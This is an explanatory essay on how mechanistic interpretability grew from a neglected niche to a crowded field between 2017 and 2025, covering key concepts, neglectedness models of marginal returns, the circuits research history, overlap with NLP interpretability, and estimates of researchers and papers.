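# How mechanistic interpretability went from neglected to crowded, 2017 to 2025

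## What do "neglected" and "crowded" mean for a research field?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal components to explain how the network computes its outputs. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes on a number of its own, called its activation. A training procedure adjusts the weights, often billions of them, until the outputs are right, so engineers can look up every number in the network and still not know how it reaches an answer. People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, want to understand this process because a network that gives good answers in testing may still go wrong later. A few people worked on mechanistic interpretability in 2017, and hundreds did by 2025.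 This growth raises the question of how much one more researcher adds to a field of hundreds compared with a field of ten.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) places mechanistic interpretability within explainable AI (XAI), the older and larger effort to explain model decisions to users. A typical XAI method scores each part of an input, such as a pixel or word, by how much it affected the output, and need not examine the network's internals. Mechanistic interpretability has a more ambitious goal, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes as a complete specification of the network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode.

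### A curve detector, and four terms

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) drew on thousands of hours of looking at individual neurons, many of them in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. They found a family of neurons there that detects curves, although nobody had trained the network to do so. Each neuron in the family fires at a curved line with a particular orientation. As the curve rotates, that neuron stops firing and the next one starts, and together they cover all orientations.

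The evidence for this is fairly good. *Curve Detectors*, the follow-up article, describes a lot of work on a single neuron. The team used a computer to generate images that activate it as strongly as possible, and got curves every time. They also drew artificial curves, some of which pushed the activation 24 standard deviations above its average. Nick Cammarata, one of the team, sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how the neuron had responded to them, and his labels matched its activations well but not perfectly. Images he had labelled as curves or imperfect curves made up 55% of the neuron's expected activation, and the team attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images.

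A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as a curve at a given angle. The activations of a layer's neurons for an image form a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A feature usually corresponds to a direction in that space, or a fixed mixture of neurons. For the curve detectors, that mixture is a single neuron.

A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out one identifiable computation. The curve detectors get most of their input from cruder curve detectors in an earlier layer. Olah and colleagues found that the weights are positive at points along the arc where the cruder detector's orientation matches the curve, and negative where the two are opposed. They then set the weights by hand from that description, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the trained ones.

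Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so the features have to share neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, demonstrated this in very small networks but warned that it was unclear how much would carry over to real ones. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the geometry using two neurons, with three colours as the features. The three features point 120 degrees apart in a plane. When one is active at strength 1, a reading along either of the other two directions gives −½. Networks of this type turn negative numbers into zero, so the one active feature is recovered exactly. When two are active at once, each is recovered at half strength. Superposition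 therefore does the network little harm as long as features are rarely active together. It is a bigger problem for researchers, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 connections that nobody can examine separately.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to undo this. It converts a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, then rebuilds the activations from that list. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises having many non-zero entries, so only a few entries are active for any one input. Ideally, each entry stands for one feature that a person can interpret.

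### The neglectedness framework

The vocabulary of neglect comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, created a framework of importance, tractability and neglectedness for comparing problems. The version with numbers is in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from a nonprofit that gives career advice. It splits the good that one extra person does into three factors:

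good done per extra person = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources per extra person)

The three factors are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order, and the intermediate units cancel. Neglectedness is the easiest to compute. In a field of N researchers, adding one raises the workforce by 1/N, which is 10% in a field of ten and under 1% in a field of 120. 80,000 Hours converts this into a score that drops two points for each tenfold increase in staff, so a problem with ten full-time staff gets 10, one with a hundred gets 8, and one with a thousand gets 6.

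Headcount matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first, leaving worse ones for later arrivals. Casual users of the framework often forget that neglect is a good sign only if others are staying away for bad reasons. If they looked and found nothing worth doing, a small headcount is evidence against entering the field.

How neglected a field looks also depends on whom you count. 80,000 Hours counts only people who aim at the problem directly and leaves incidental contributions to the tractability factor. It also concedes that defining a problem narrowly can make it look more pressing. This applies to interpretability, where the count is small if it covers only people who call their work mechanistic, and far larger if it includes the rest of explainable AI. The boundary also shifts over time. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka point out that probing, an older family of methods for testing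 what information a network's activations hold, is now often considered mechanistic.

### From ten researchers to 120

If importance and tractability stay fixed while a field grows, their product is a constant, k, and one more researcher in a field of N adds about k/N of value. Summing those additions as the field grows gives a total value of k ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm, plus a constant that depends on where the count starts.

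One argument for treating tractability as fixed comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt, who proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for fields that contain many different problems while writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford. His companion post explains that the law would follow if the difficulty of problems ranges over several orders of magnitude and hard problems are on average no more valuable than easy ones. For example, if a field has ten problems that take a month each, ten that take ten months and ten that take a hundred, the three batches take 10, 100 and 1,000 months of work, and each yields about the same benefit. Every tenfold increase in effort then adds about the same benefit, so returns are logarithmic. The law roughly holds even if researchers don't choose problems cleverly. In one of his spreadsheet examples, people work on all the problems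 in parallel, knowing nothing about them, and a fivefold rise in resources cuts the marginal return to about a quarter, close to the fifth that the law predicts.

If a field grows from 10 researchers to 120, its total value roughly doubles, from k ln 10 (2.3k) to k ln 120 (4.8k). The marginal return, meaning what one more researcher adds, falls twelvefold, from k/10 to k/120. The average value per researcher falls only about sixfold, so anyone who judges the field by that average will overrate what a newcomer can add. Together, the 110 later arrivals still add 2.5k, slightly more than the original ten.

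The twelvefold fall is more robust than the doubling, which depends on the convention that a lone researcher produces zero value (ln 1 = 0). A different starting constant would change the doubling.

A growing field can produce good papers at a steady rate while the contribution of each extra person falls steeply, which makes the decline easy to miss from inside the field. This happens if the number of researchers rises by the same percentage every year and returns are logarithmic. In 1978, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher inferred logarithmic returns in science because first-rate discoveries had come at a roughly constant rate while resources grew exponentially.

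The logarithm is less trustworthy for a young field than for an old one. Cotton-Barratt says that the approximation breaks down at the start and end of a field, and cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors with the number of all contributors. The relationship was logarithmic in mature fields but looked like a square root in new ones. With a square root, going from 10 to 120 researchers cuts the marginal return by a factor of 3.5, rather than 12 with a logarithm. Cotton-Barratt doubts that a count of good contributors is much of a proxy for progress, which seems fair. Funders haven't settled on one curve either. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, Open Philanthropy thinks of returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 it modelled the returns of GiveWell, which recommends charities, with a flatter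 curve. On that curve, the same growth in headcount would cut the marginal return by a factor of about 2.5.

### When more people make each person more useful

On all of these curves, a newcomer adds more when the field is smaller. The main objection is that this is wrong for very small fields. *A cause can be too neglected*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this point about obscure animal-welfare problems such as the treatment of baitfish. The first people to take on such a problem have no earlier work to build on and no mentors. They have to found an organisation full of beginners and raise money from people who have never heard of the issue. Until this groundwork is done, an extra person may add more than the previous one did.

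Interpretability in 2020 fits this description rather well. Olah and colleagues wrote that the field had no consensus on what to study, which methods to use or how to judge results. They compared it to what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn described as science without a paradigm, in which researchers struggle to be productive. Reviewers can't help much when they don't know what a good result looks like, and newcomers have to write their own software first if none exists.

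If total value is (k/2) ln(1 + (N/20)²), the set-up phase lasts until the field has about 20 researchers, a number invented to illustrate the phase's effect on the curve. The table gives the marginal return at different field sizes, with each curve scaled to equal 1 at ten researchers.

| Researchers | Logarithmic | Square root | With set-up costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
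| 20 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.25 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 120 | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

With set-up costs, the best time to join is in the middle, and someone who joins a field of 40 adds as much as someone who joins a field of ten. But measured in k rather than relative to the ten-person field, someone who joins 120 others adds about 0.008k under both the logarithmic curve and the set-up curve. The objection about set-up costs therefore lowers the estimate for people who arrive very early but barely changes it for people who arrive late.

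It also matters who is deciding. A single person who joins a two-person field may achieve little, while a funder who can pay for twenty people at once gets the field past the set-up stage. A commenter on the baitfish essay reasonably concluded that a measure of neglectedness should depend on the size of the investment. The set-up curve also understates what pioneers contribute, because it attributes the benefit of shared tools to people who arrive once the tools exist. The value of the pioneers' head start depends on timing, which a static curve leaves out.

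The objection is plausible, but the size of the effect is unclear. Its author calls it a minor argument and says the information gained from exploring a new problem can outweigh it. 80,000 Hours says returns might increase at very small scales, but is unsure even of that. Cotton-Barratt, by contrast, suspects that returns early in a field may be higher than the logarithm implies. Both effects could occur at once, since a new field can have many easy problems but nobody equipped to solve them.

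### Four ways to be crowded

Here, a field is crowded when so many people work in it that one more would add much less than in an available alternative. People who call a field crowded may mean any of at least four conditions, and a field can meet one without meeting the others.

The k/N model describes a field with too few open ideas, where the good problems are gone and newcomers duplicate or polish existing work. A headcount is weak evidence of this, because more work in a field often increases the number of questions people are asking, as Cotton-Barratt observes. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* adds that the average can hide a lot of variation, since a hundred people may share one method while two try another.

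A field can have many open problems and still be short of mentors and jobs. If a hundred people apply for ten jobs, a good applicant who gets one mostly displaces another good applicant, so she adds only the difference between what the two of them would have done. More applicants don't ease the shortage, which takes money for new jobs and time for junior researchers to become senior enough to supervise. Very new fields also lack mentors, so the same shortage can appear both early and late in a field's growth.

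Someone allocating people across AI safety will care about each agenda's share of researchers, where an agenda is a research programme with shared methods and a stated route to making AI safer. 80,000 Hours recommends that a group think about the ideal spread of people over problems rather than the single best problem. *Concave and convex altruism* shows that two equally promising causes should get equal budgets when returns diminish. If two agendas have the same k and 130 researchers between them, a split of 120 and 10 yields 7.1k in total, while an even split yields 8.3k. But if the larger agenda's k is twelve times the smaller one's, 120 and 10 is the best split. A large share therefore shows crowding only to someone who already has a view on how promising the agendas are, which is usually the question in dispute.

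Mechanistic interpretability looks least crowded when compared with machine learning as a whole. In the Web of Science database, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found 23 publications for 2024 under "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning", against 960 under "interpretable machine learning", which is itself only a small part of machine learning. The 23 is certainly an undercount, since much of the field's work appears on blogs and forums that the database doesn't index. Even with ten times as many publications, the field would be a small specialty by the standards of academic computer science, though it can still have too few supervisors for its applicants.

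## Was interpretability really neglected between 2017 and 2020?

Only eleven people wrote the four papers that led from pictures of single neurons in 2017 to circuits in 2020. Chris Olah, who coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", and Ludwig Schubert worked on all four. The field was tiny if it includes only these eleven, but many other researchers were trying to explain neural networks in the same years, and some had been looking inside language models since 2016. Whether the field was neglected depends on how much these other researchers' work overlapped with the work of those eleven.

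### From neurons to circuits

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) generated images that show what a neuron responds to. The method starts from random noise. At each step, a computer calculates how changing each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, then adjusts the pixels slightly to increase it. Without safeguards, this produces a noisy pattern that activates the neuron strongly but doesn't resemble anything in a photograph. Much of the skill is in preventing this, for example by shifting, rotating or scaling the image slightly before each step so that fragile patterns don't survive.

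A single generated image can still mislead. One neuron's image looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. The team then generated several images together, rewarding them for differing from each other. Some had no eyes, so the neuron seemed to respond mainly to fur. It also responded to a photograph of a spoon with a similar colour and texture. The team had already found the neuron that responds to both cats and cars, and took it as a sign that single neurons may be the wrong unit of study.

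*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) combined such images with attribution, the scoring that typical XAI methods do. Researchers usually displayed attribution as a saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels that most influenced the answer. The team thought pixels were a poor unit because a pixel's meaning depends on the pixels around it, so they scored internal neurons instead. They multiplied each neuron's activation by the rate at which raising it would raise the output, and labelled each neuron with its generated image. A user could then see that a floppy-ear detector had helped the network recognise a labrador. The scores were rough, and the team suspected that no existing attribution method was quite right. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018), both at Google Brain, an AI research group, traced this work back to DeepDream, a 2015 Google program known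 for its psychedelic images.

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues tried to show a whole layer at once. They ran a million photographs through InceptionV1, the image classifier in which the curve detectors were found, and recorded the activations at one random position in each. An algorithm then placed these activations on a flat map, with similar ones close together. The team divided the map into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell and generated an image for each average.

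By then Olah and Schubert had moved to OpenAI, while the other three authors were at Google. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* (2019) shows how such a map revealed that the network used noodles as evidence that a pan was a wok. Adding noodles to the corner of a picture fooled the network 45% of the time. The atlas is limited to the activations that the sampled photographs produce.

In *Zoom In* (March 2020), Olah and five colleagues at OpenAI moved from studying neurons to studying the weights between them. They made three claims they called speculative: features are the basic units of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. They had only anecdotal evidence for the third, mainly that curve detectors and one other type of simple detector appeared in several vision networks.

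Their evidence for circuits was better. For example, they found that InceptionV1 detects dog heads facing left and right through separate pathways, which inhibit each other before a later layer combines them. According to Olah's 2020 slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals that faced right. If their account of the circuit had been wrong, removing the detector should not have had this effect. Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well.

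The slides also contain a rare headcount, which shows that people doing the research were scarcer than people interested in it. About ten researchers at several institutions were working on circuits projects, about 20 people were active in the project's Slack channel, and more than 300 had joined it.

### A journal that was supposed to help

All four papers appeared in *Distill*, an online journal that Olah co-edited. Russell (2017) reported in *Google Launches New Machine Learning Journal* that Google was launching it with OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research, the research arm of a startup investor. Olah already had a large audience, and wrote in a farewell post on his blog (colah, 2017) that people had read its articles more than two million times. But blog posts don't count for much in university hiring. *Distill* offered peer review and the identifiers that let other researchers cite an article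 formally, along with interactive diagrams that a PDF can't hold.

After a little over a year, the journal's editors reported in Distill (2018) that it had attracted more than a million unique readers and published 12 papers, which other researchers had cited 23 times each on average. That average would have put it in the top 2% of indexed journals, although the editors admitted that the comparison was somewhat unfair to journals that publish more. The editors were volunteers with research jobs, and they were already struggling with the workload, because mentoring for a single article could take them 20 to 80 hours. The pool of potential authors was also small, and many of them knew each other.

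In July 2021 the editors put *Distill* on a hiatus that became indefinite. They explained in Distill (2021) that they no longer believed publishing in a journal would get work taken seriously, because open-minded institutions took good work seriously wherever it appeared and conservative ones ignored it even in a journal. They now thought the main obstacle was the effort each article took and the unusual mix of scientific and design skill it required.

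Academic credit may still have mattered. If the journal barely changed how institutions judged the work, we can't tell from it what would have happened if they had started to reward that work. The episode is consistent with the extra work of setting up a very small field, in which the few people able to do the research also have to edit, teach and build the tools.

### Olah's case for joining

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* is the best record of why Olah thought more people should join. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger wrote it in 2019 after long discussions with Olah, and he warns that it is his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs.

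On this account, the most important use of interpretability was to inspect a network before anyone deployed it. Olah's team at OpenAI was practising with an "auditing game". One researcher alters a network, perhaps so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another then has to work out what changed, using only interpretability tools and without looking at the network's mistakes. Olah hoped that researchers who could reliably win this game could also catch dangerous flaws.

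Hubinger also gives two reasons why so few people were doing the work. Machine learning researchers built careers by beating benchmark records, which interpretability research rarely did. Many people in AI safety also doubted that anyone could understand a large network thoroughly, though Olah thought it was possible with enough effort, even if the resulting explanation was as long as an operating system's source code. Career incentives would be a bad reason for others to stay away, and so a good sign for a newcomer, but doubts about feasibility would be a good reason if they were correct.

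Olah predicted that newcomers would find plenty of easy results over the next few years. He was mostly right, if "easy" means that nobody had found the results before. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reconstructed InceptionV1's curve-detection algorithm from its weights. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, a mechanism that helps a language model continue a repeated pattern. Given "ABABA", one component finds an earlier "A", and another attends to the "B" after it. But these results did not come quickly, since the original team had spent thousands of hours on neurons.

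He also said that people without much computing power could contribute. That was true of the early work, because InceptionV1, a 2014 model, is small by later standards and the team published its software. Once the field turned to large language models, people without much computing power depended on others to train and release the models they studied. In 2024 the nonprofit EleutherAI announced sparse autoencoders for every layer of one version of Llama 3, a model that Meta had paid to train.

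Another of his arguments was that the work would appeal to people who valued traditional science over chasing benchmarks. It may have, but *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field by two language model researchers, emphasises that newcomers often joined because they had heard arguments that language models threatened human survival and that understanding the models would reduce the danger. This is the judgement of two well-placed observers, and a survey of newcomers might give a more mixed picture.

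The prediction about recruits looks weakest. Olah wanted to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who study how the parts of a cell interact, because they already knew how to investigate complicated circuits. The field adopted ideas from both disciplines but seems to have gained fewer people from them. Olah and colleagues credit the neuroscientist Brian Wandell with pressing them in 2019 about tuning curves, which show how a neuron's response changes as a stimulus rotates, and they took the idea of recurring circuit "motifs" from systems biology. Saphra and Wiegreffe name MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, as a key way in for recruits from outside machine learning. Olah was right that the field could grow by recruiting outsiders, but more of them seem to have come from the safety movement than from biology.

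### The larger field next door

Explaining neural networks was still a well-known concern. DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a four-year programme on explainable AI in 2017. Two popular tools, LIME and SHAP, date from 2016 and 2017. LIME makes many small changes to an input and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in output. SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the parts of the input. Both can explain a prediction without examining the network's internal workings, which circuits researchers were trying to understand.

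Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote in 2017 that a field of neural network interpretability had already formed. They listed ten earlier contributions to the technique of generating images for neurons, the first from 2009. Other researchers had also suggested that networks contain meaningful features and that different networks learn similar ones before Olah and colleagues wrote about these ideas in 2020, and Olah and colleagues did not claim that all their ideas were new.

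The circuits work differed from most interpretability research in computer vision because it aimed to reverse engineer networks. Olah wrote in his slides that reverse engineering a network "generally isn't what interpretability research aims to do". Saphra and Wiegreffe describe saliency maps as the dominant method in computer vision, and say that Olah chose the word "mechanistic" to distinguish his approach from them. Saliency maps were also facing growing criticism at the time.

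The overlap was much greater in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. NLP researchers had been publishing analyses of the internals of language networks since 2016. They often used probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. Other groups linked individual neurons to sentiment or grammar, and some altered the neurons to check that they affected the output.

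These researchers also had their own venues. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and Saphra and Wiegreffe say it immediately became one of the most popular workshops at any conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main professional body in NLP. In 2020 the ACL gave interpretability its own track at its main conference. So when circuits research had about ten people, this neighbouring group, which also studied networks from the inside, was already large enough to have its own programme committee.

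Machine learning researchers could easily miss it, because they paid much more attention to vision than to language. Saphra found that over three times as many papers at ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, cited the main computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference.

### Two communities, one kind of model

The separation mattered little while Olah's group studied images. In 2021, after some of its members moved to Anthropic, the work shifted to language models, where NLP researchers had been pursuing similar aims for years. Until mid-2023, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the newer community shared most of its findings on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some of its members opposed publishing at all because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI. Many NLP researchers didn't know the community existed.

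When the newer group began publishing at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained that it was rediscovering their results. One joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one paper ignored about five years of relevant research, including direct precedents and better baselines.

Activation patching is a clear example. A researcher copies an activation from one run of a model into another, and if the output changes, that activation matters to the behaviour under study. In his popular guide to the field, Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the newer community, attributed the technique to a 2022 paper, but Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two groups had used it in 2020.

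Ignoring the older literature can mean repeating its errors, which does more harm than a mistaken attribution. NLP researchers had found that, without proper controls, many probes appeared to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. They learned to use stricter baselines and to test whether the information a probe found affected the model's behaviour. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that sparse autoencoders face many of the same objections, and that recent calls to check them by intervening on the model repeat an earlier debate.

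The charge of "rediscovery" is fair for some methods but too broad for the whole field. Much of the evidence consists of social media posts, and some of these were milder than the word suggests. Belinkov called the paper he criticised "important work". Another critic, Yoav Artzi, thought a reported ability of language models was probably not new but accepted that current models were probably much better at it. The newer research also made advances. NLP researchers had described predictable individual attention heads, the components that move information between words, but the work on induction heads explained how pairs of them work together. Saphra and Wiegreffe say this excited the older community too. They also call the newer approach "crucial and novel" within computer vision.

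Nanda's own defence was less convincing. He wrote in his guide that mechanistic work "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste, but that isn't a difference in method. He classed activation patching as mechanistic but excluded the 2022 paper he credited with it. Saphra and Wiegreffe sort papers by the lead authors' backgrounds and networks, so the two groups differ in social connections almost by definition. This is a reasonable way to describe communities, but it can't show how much of either group's research was original.

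The two sides have since partly merged. BlackboxNLP invited mechanistic researchers to a panel in 2023, where Nanda conceded that his community had not engaged with specialist NLP venues. Established NLP researchers now speak at mechanistic workshops, and many call their own work mechanistic, partly because students and funders like the label. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular. They expect that many of the newcomers would leave if the AI safety movement lost faith in the approach, but that others would stay because they are curious.

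### How neglected was it?

The broad question of how neural networks reach their answers was not neglected in 2017, and it was even less neglected by 2020. The case for neglect is strongest for reading a vision network's algorithms from its weights, one feature at a time, which about ten people were doing. Most researchers in neighbouring areas weren't attempting this, so the size of explainable AI is weak evidence of how many opportunities remained.

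The safety motive was neglected too. NLP researchers cared about the social effects of their work, but few people in explainable AI were working towards a detailed understanding of networks that could help prevent a catastrophe, and many in AI safety thought such an understanding was out of reach. Understanding 3,000 neurons in one small image classifier partly answered those doubts, but it left open whether the method would work on much larger networks.

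The model in which one more researcher in a field of N adds k/N can also account for overlap with other fields. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 500 people work in neighbouring fields and a tenth of their work would substitute for circuits research. The effective size of the field is then 10 + 50 = 60 rather than 10, so a newcomer adds k/60, a sixth of k/10. If only 1% of the neighbours' work is a substitute, the effective size is 15 and the newcomer adds k/15, two-thirds of k/10.

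Vision in 2020 was probably closer to the 1% case, since a saliency map can't replace an account of a circuit. But for language models, NLP researchers already had probes, neuron studies and activation patching. Someone who moved from vision circuits to language models in 2021 was entering a busier field than they would have guessed by counting the people who called themselves mechanistic, and could have saved some effort by reading the BlackboxNLP proceedings first.

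## How many people and papers has the field had, year by year?

Mechanistic interpretability had about ten active researchers in 2020 and probably the equivalent of 100 to 300 people working full time by 2025. Nobody seems to have counted the people every year, so evidence for the years in between comes from a list of organisations, counts of papers and the size of workshops. All three grew steeply, but they measure different things, and some of the growth in papers came from people already in the field.

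### People

The most detailed headcount comes from Stephen McAleese, who listed the organisations working on technical AI safety in September 2025, with each one's founding year, main area and estimated staff. He searched for organisations with Gemini Deep Research, Google's automated research tool, and estimated their size from their websites. He put the active organisations at 620 full-time-equivalent staff in total, about twice his estimate for all of technical AI safety in 2022.

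Ten organisations are labelled "interpretability", and together they have 122 staff, a fifth of the total. Anthropic accounts for 40 of them, the startup Goodfire for 29, the nonprofit Transluce for 15 and David Bau's university research group for 12. The other six organisations have 26 between them. Six of the ten organisations, with 57 staff in all, started in 2024.

The count is least reliable for the large AI companies, because each organisation gets only one label. All 40 of Anthropic's people count as interpretability researchers, yet Anthropic also has a separate alignment team, and in May 2026 its research page listed 50 posts under alignment and 35 under interpretability. McAleese may have meant the 40 to cover only the interpretability team, in which case the label is right but the 620 leaves out the rest of Anthropic's safety staff. Google DeepMind and OpenAI add nobody to the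 122, because DeepMind's 30 safety researchers are counted under miscellaneous research and OpenAI's 15 under the safety of language models. Yet DeepMind has a mechanistic interpretability team, which Neel Nanda runs.

If McAleese's staff estimates are right, the true figure for these twelve organisations lies roughly between 82 FTEs, which leaves out Anthropic altogether, and 167, which keeps Anthropic and adds everyone at DeepMind and OpenAI. On the k/N model of marginal returns, a newcomer would contribute about twice as much at the low end of that range as at the high end. Even growth from ten people to 82 would have cut a newcomer's contribution about eightfold, so the mislabelling doesn't change the conclusion that the field became much less neglected.

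The list gives each organisation's founding date but only one staff figure, from 2025, so it isn't a reliable guide to how many people worked in the field in earlier years. Adding up the staff of the organisations that existed in each year gives 40 people in 2021, 57 in 2022, 65 in 2023 and 122 in 2024. But this assumes that Anthropic had its 2025 team from the day it opened, when only about ten people anywhere had been working on circuits the year before.

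The labels also describe what organisations were doing in 2025, so they miss some earlier work. In November 2022, Conjecture's *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022) named five organisations working on the topic: Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood Research and Conjecture itself, an AI safety company in London. Only Anthropic has the interpretability label in McAleese's list. Redwood, for example, is under AI control, the study of how to use AI models safely even if they can't be trusted. The list therefore makes the field look smaller in 2022 than it was, and exaggerates how much of the growth came in 2024.

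Conjecture wrote that interest had surged over the previous two to three years. It attributed much of the field's growth to new teams within organisations, and said there were also many more independent researchers, though they were harder to count. It gave no total, and there is no good headcount for 2022.

The 2025 list leaves out most academics too. Only two of its ten interpretability organisations are university groups. Critics of the list noted that many people work on AI safety in universities or Chinese research institutes without belonging to a self-described AI safety organisation. McAleese accepted that he had counted people at such organisations as a proxy for the size of the field. The critics also thought he had overcounted in places, since not everyone at a safety organisation works on safety, but they expected the omissions to matter more.

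A list like McAleese's can miss many people. According to *Neel Nanda*, a profile from MATS, the training programme for AI safety researchers, Nanda alone has supervised about 50 of the programme's alumni. That is more people than the list gives for any interpretability organisation. Some of these alumni presumably work at the listed organisations, and others may have left the field. The list leaves out the rest, because from MATS it counts only the 20 or so people who run the programme, and it puts them under a different label.

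People inside the field tend to give higher and vaguer figures. In July 2025, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, said the field had grown from "probably a handful of people" five years earlier to "potentially hundreds". His first figure fits Olah's estimate that about ten researchers were working on circuits in 2020. The second could easily include students and people who spend part of their time on interpretability, so it doesn't really conflict with 122 FTEs at ten organisations.

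Growth from 10 people to 122 over five years is about 65% a year, and growth from 10 to 200 is about 82%. The number of people in the field therefore probably grew somewhat less than twofold in an average year. In McAleese's model, technical AI safety as a whole grew 21% a year, but the model covers the period since 2010 and has the same problem with undated staff numbers.

### Papers

In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) collected 80,814 papers that five leading AI conferences accepted between 2017 and 2025. The conferences were ACL, which specialises in language, CVPR, which specialises in vision, and ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, which cover machine learning in general.

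Khanbayov and Kurban used a program called KeyBERT to find each paper's topics from its title and any keywords its authors supplied. KeyBERT converts this text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same for each candidate phrase, and ranks the phrases by how closely their lists match the text's. A further rule keeps it from choosing several phrases that mean almost the same thing. They then compared the results with a fixed vocabulary for each conference, so that they could count variants such as "LLM" and "large language model" together.

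A count of papers at five conferences found 13 on mechanistic interpretability in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. The number doubled in 2024 and grew 3.7-fold in 2025, an average of 2.8-fold a year. The conferences also grew, from 12,121 papers in 2023 to 19,800 in 2025, but only by about 1.3-fold a year, so mechanistic interpretability's share of papers rose from 0.11% to 0.19% and then to 0.51%.

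Growth in language model research also explains only part of the rise in mechanistic interpretability papers. The number of papers with "language model" among their keywords roughly quadrupled, from 944 in 2023 to 3,720 in 2025, while the number of mechanistic interpretability papers grew almost eightfold. For every thousand language model papers, there were 14 mechanistic interpretability papers in 2023 and 27 in 2025.

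Relabelling is another possible explanation, since many NLP researchers now call their work mechanistic. If authors had only switched labels, the number of papers using the older keyword, "interpretability", should have fallen. It rose instead, and the peak year between 2023 and 2025 had 4.4 times as many papers as 2022. This is only weak evidence against relabelling, because some authors could have switched labels even as the total grew.

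The absolute numbers are certainly too low. A paper about circuits or sparse autoencoders can go uncounted if its title and keywords don't mention mechanistic interpretability. This effect can be large. Khanbayov and Kurban found about 595 papers in 2025 under the label "reinforcement learning", but 1,202 when they included variants such as "deep reinforcement learning". They also excluded workshop papers, and acknowledge that this may undercount young topics.

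A list compiled by Alice Rigg gives a rough check on the undercount. She went through about 4,000 titles of ICLR 2025 submissions, using search terms such as "mechanistic", "interpretability" and "sparse", and listed the relevant papers by hand. She considered the first 120 or so the best. If we assume ICLR accepted a third of those 120, they would make up about 1.1% of its papers, about twice the 0.51% that the keyword method finds across the five conferences. Part of that gap may exist because ICLR attracts more interpretability research than a vision conference does, and because some of Rigg's other search terms, such as "scaling law", are only loosely connected to the field. Still, a true count of around 200 papers in 2025 is plausible.

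Counts from publication databases are lower but grew at a similar rate. In Web of Science, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found 3 publications on mechanistic interpretability for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024. This count also grew by an average factor of 2.8 a year, although the first two numbers are so small that a few papers would change that rate. Publications on explainable AI rose from 934 to 1,963 over the same period, so in 2024 they still outnumbered those on mechanistic interpretability by about 85 to 1.

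These database counts are unreliable. A Web of Science search in April 2025 returned only 24 papers for "mechanistic interpretability" in total, yet the yearly figures from a search three weeks later add up to 35 for 2022 to 2024 alone. Other databases return too many papers, because scientists in many fields use the word "mechanistic". Most of the results in PubMed, which covers medicine, were not about explaining neural networks. One combined machine learning with a mechanistic model of a brain tumour. Web of Science listed fewer papers for 2024 than Khanbayov and Kurban found at just five conferences, so its figures are best used as a check on the direction of growth.

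### Do more papers mean more people?

*Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) attributes nearly all of the long-run growth in papers across computer science to growth in the number of authors, rather than in output per author. It also attributes most of the growth between 2022 and 2025 to more authors, even though many scientists were starting to write with the help of AI in those years.

The number of mechanistic interpretability conference papers must have grown faster than the workforce. If both had grown at the same rate, there would have been only about 16 FTEs in 2023, compared with 122 in 2025. That isn't credible, because five organisations were already working on the topic in 2022, along with many academics and independent researchers.

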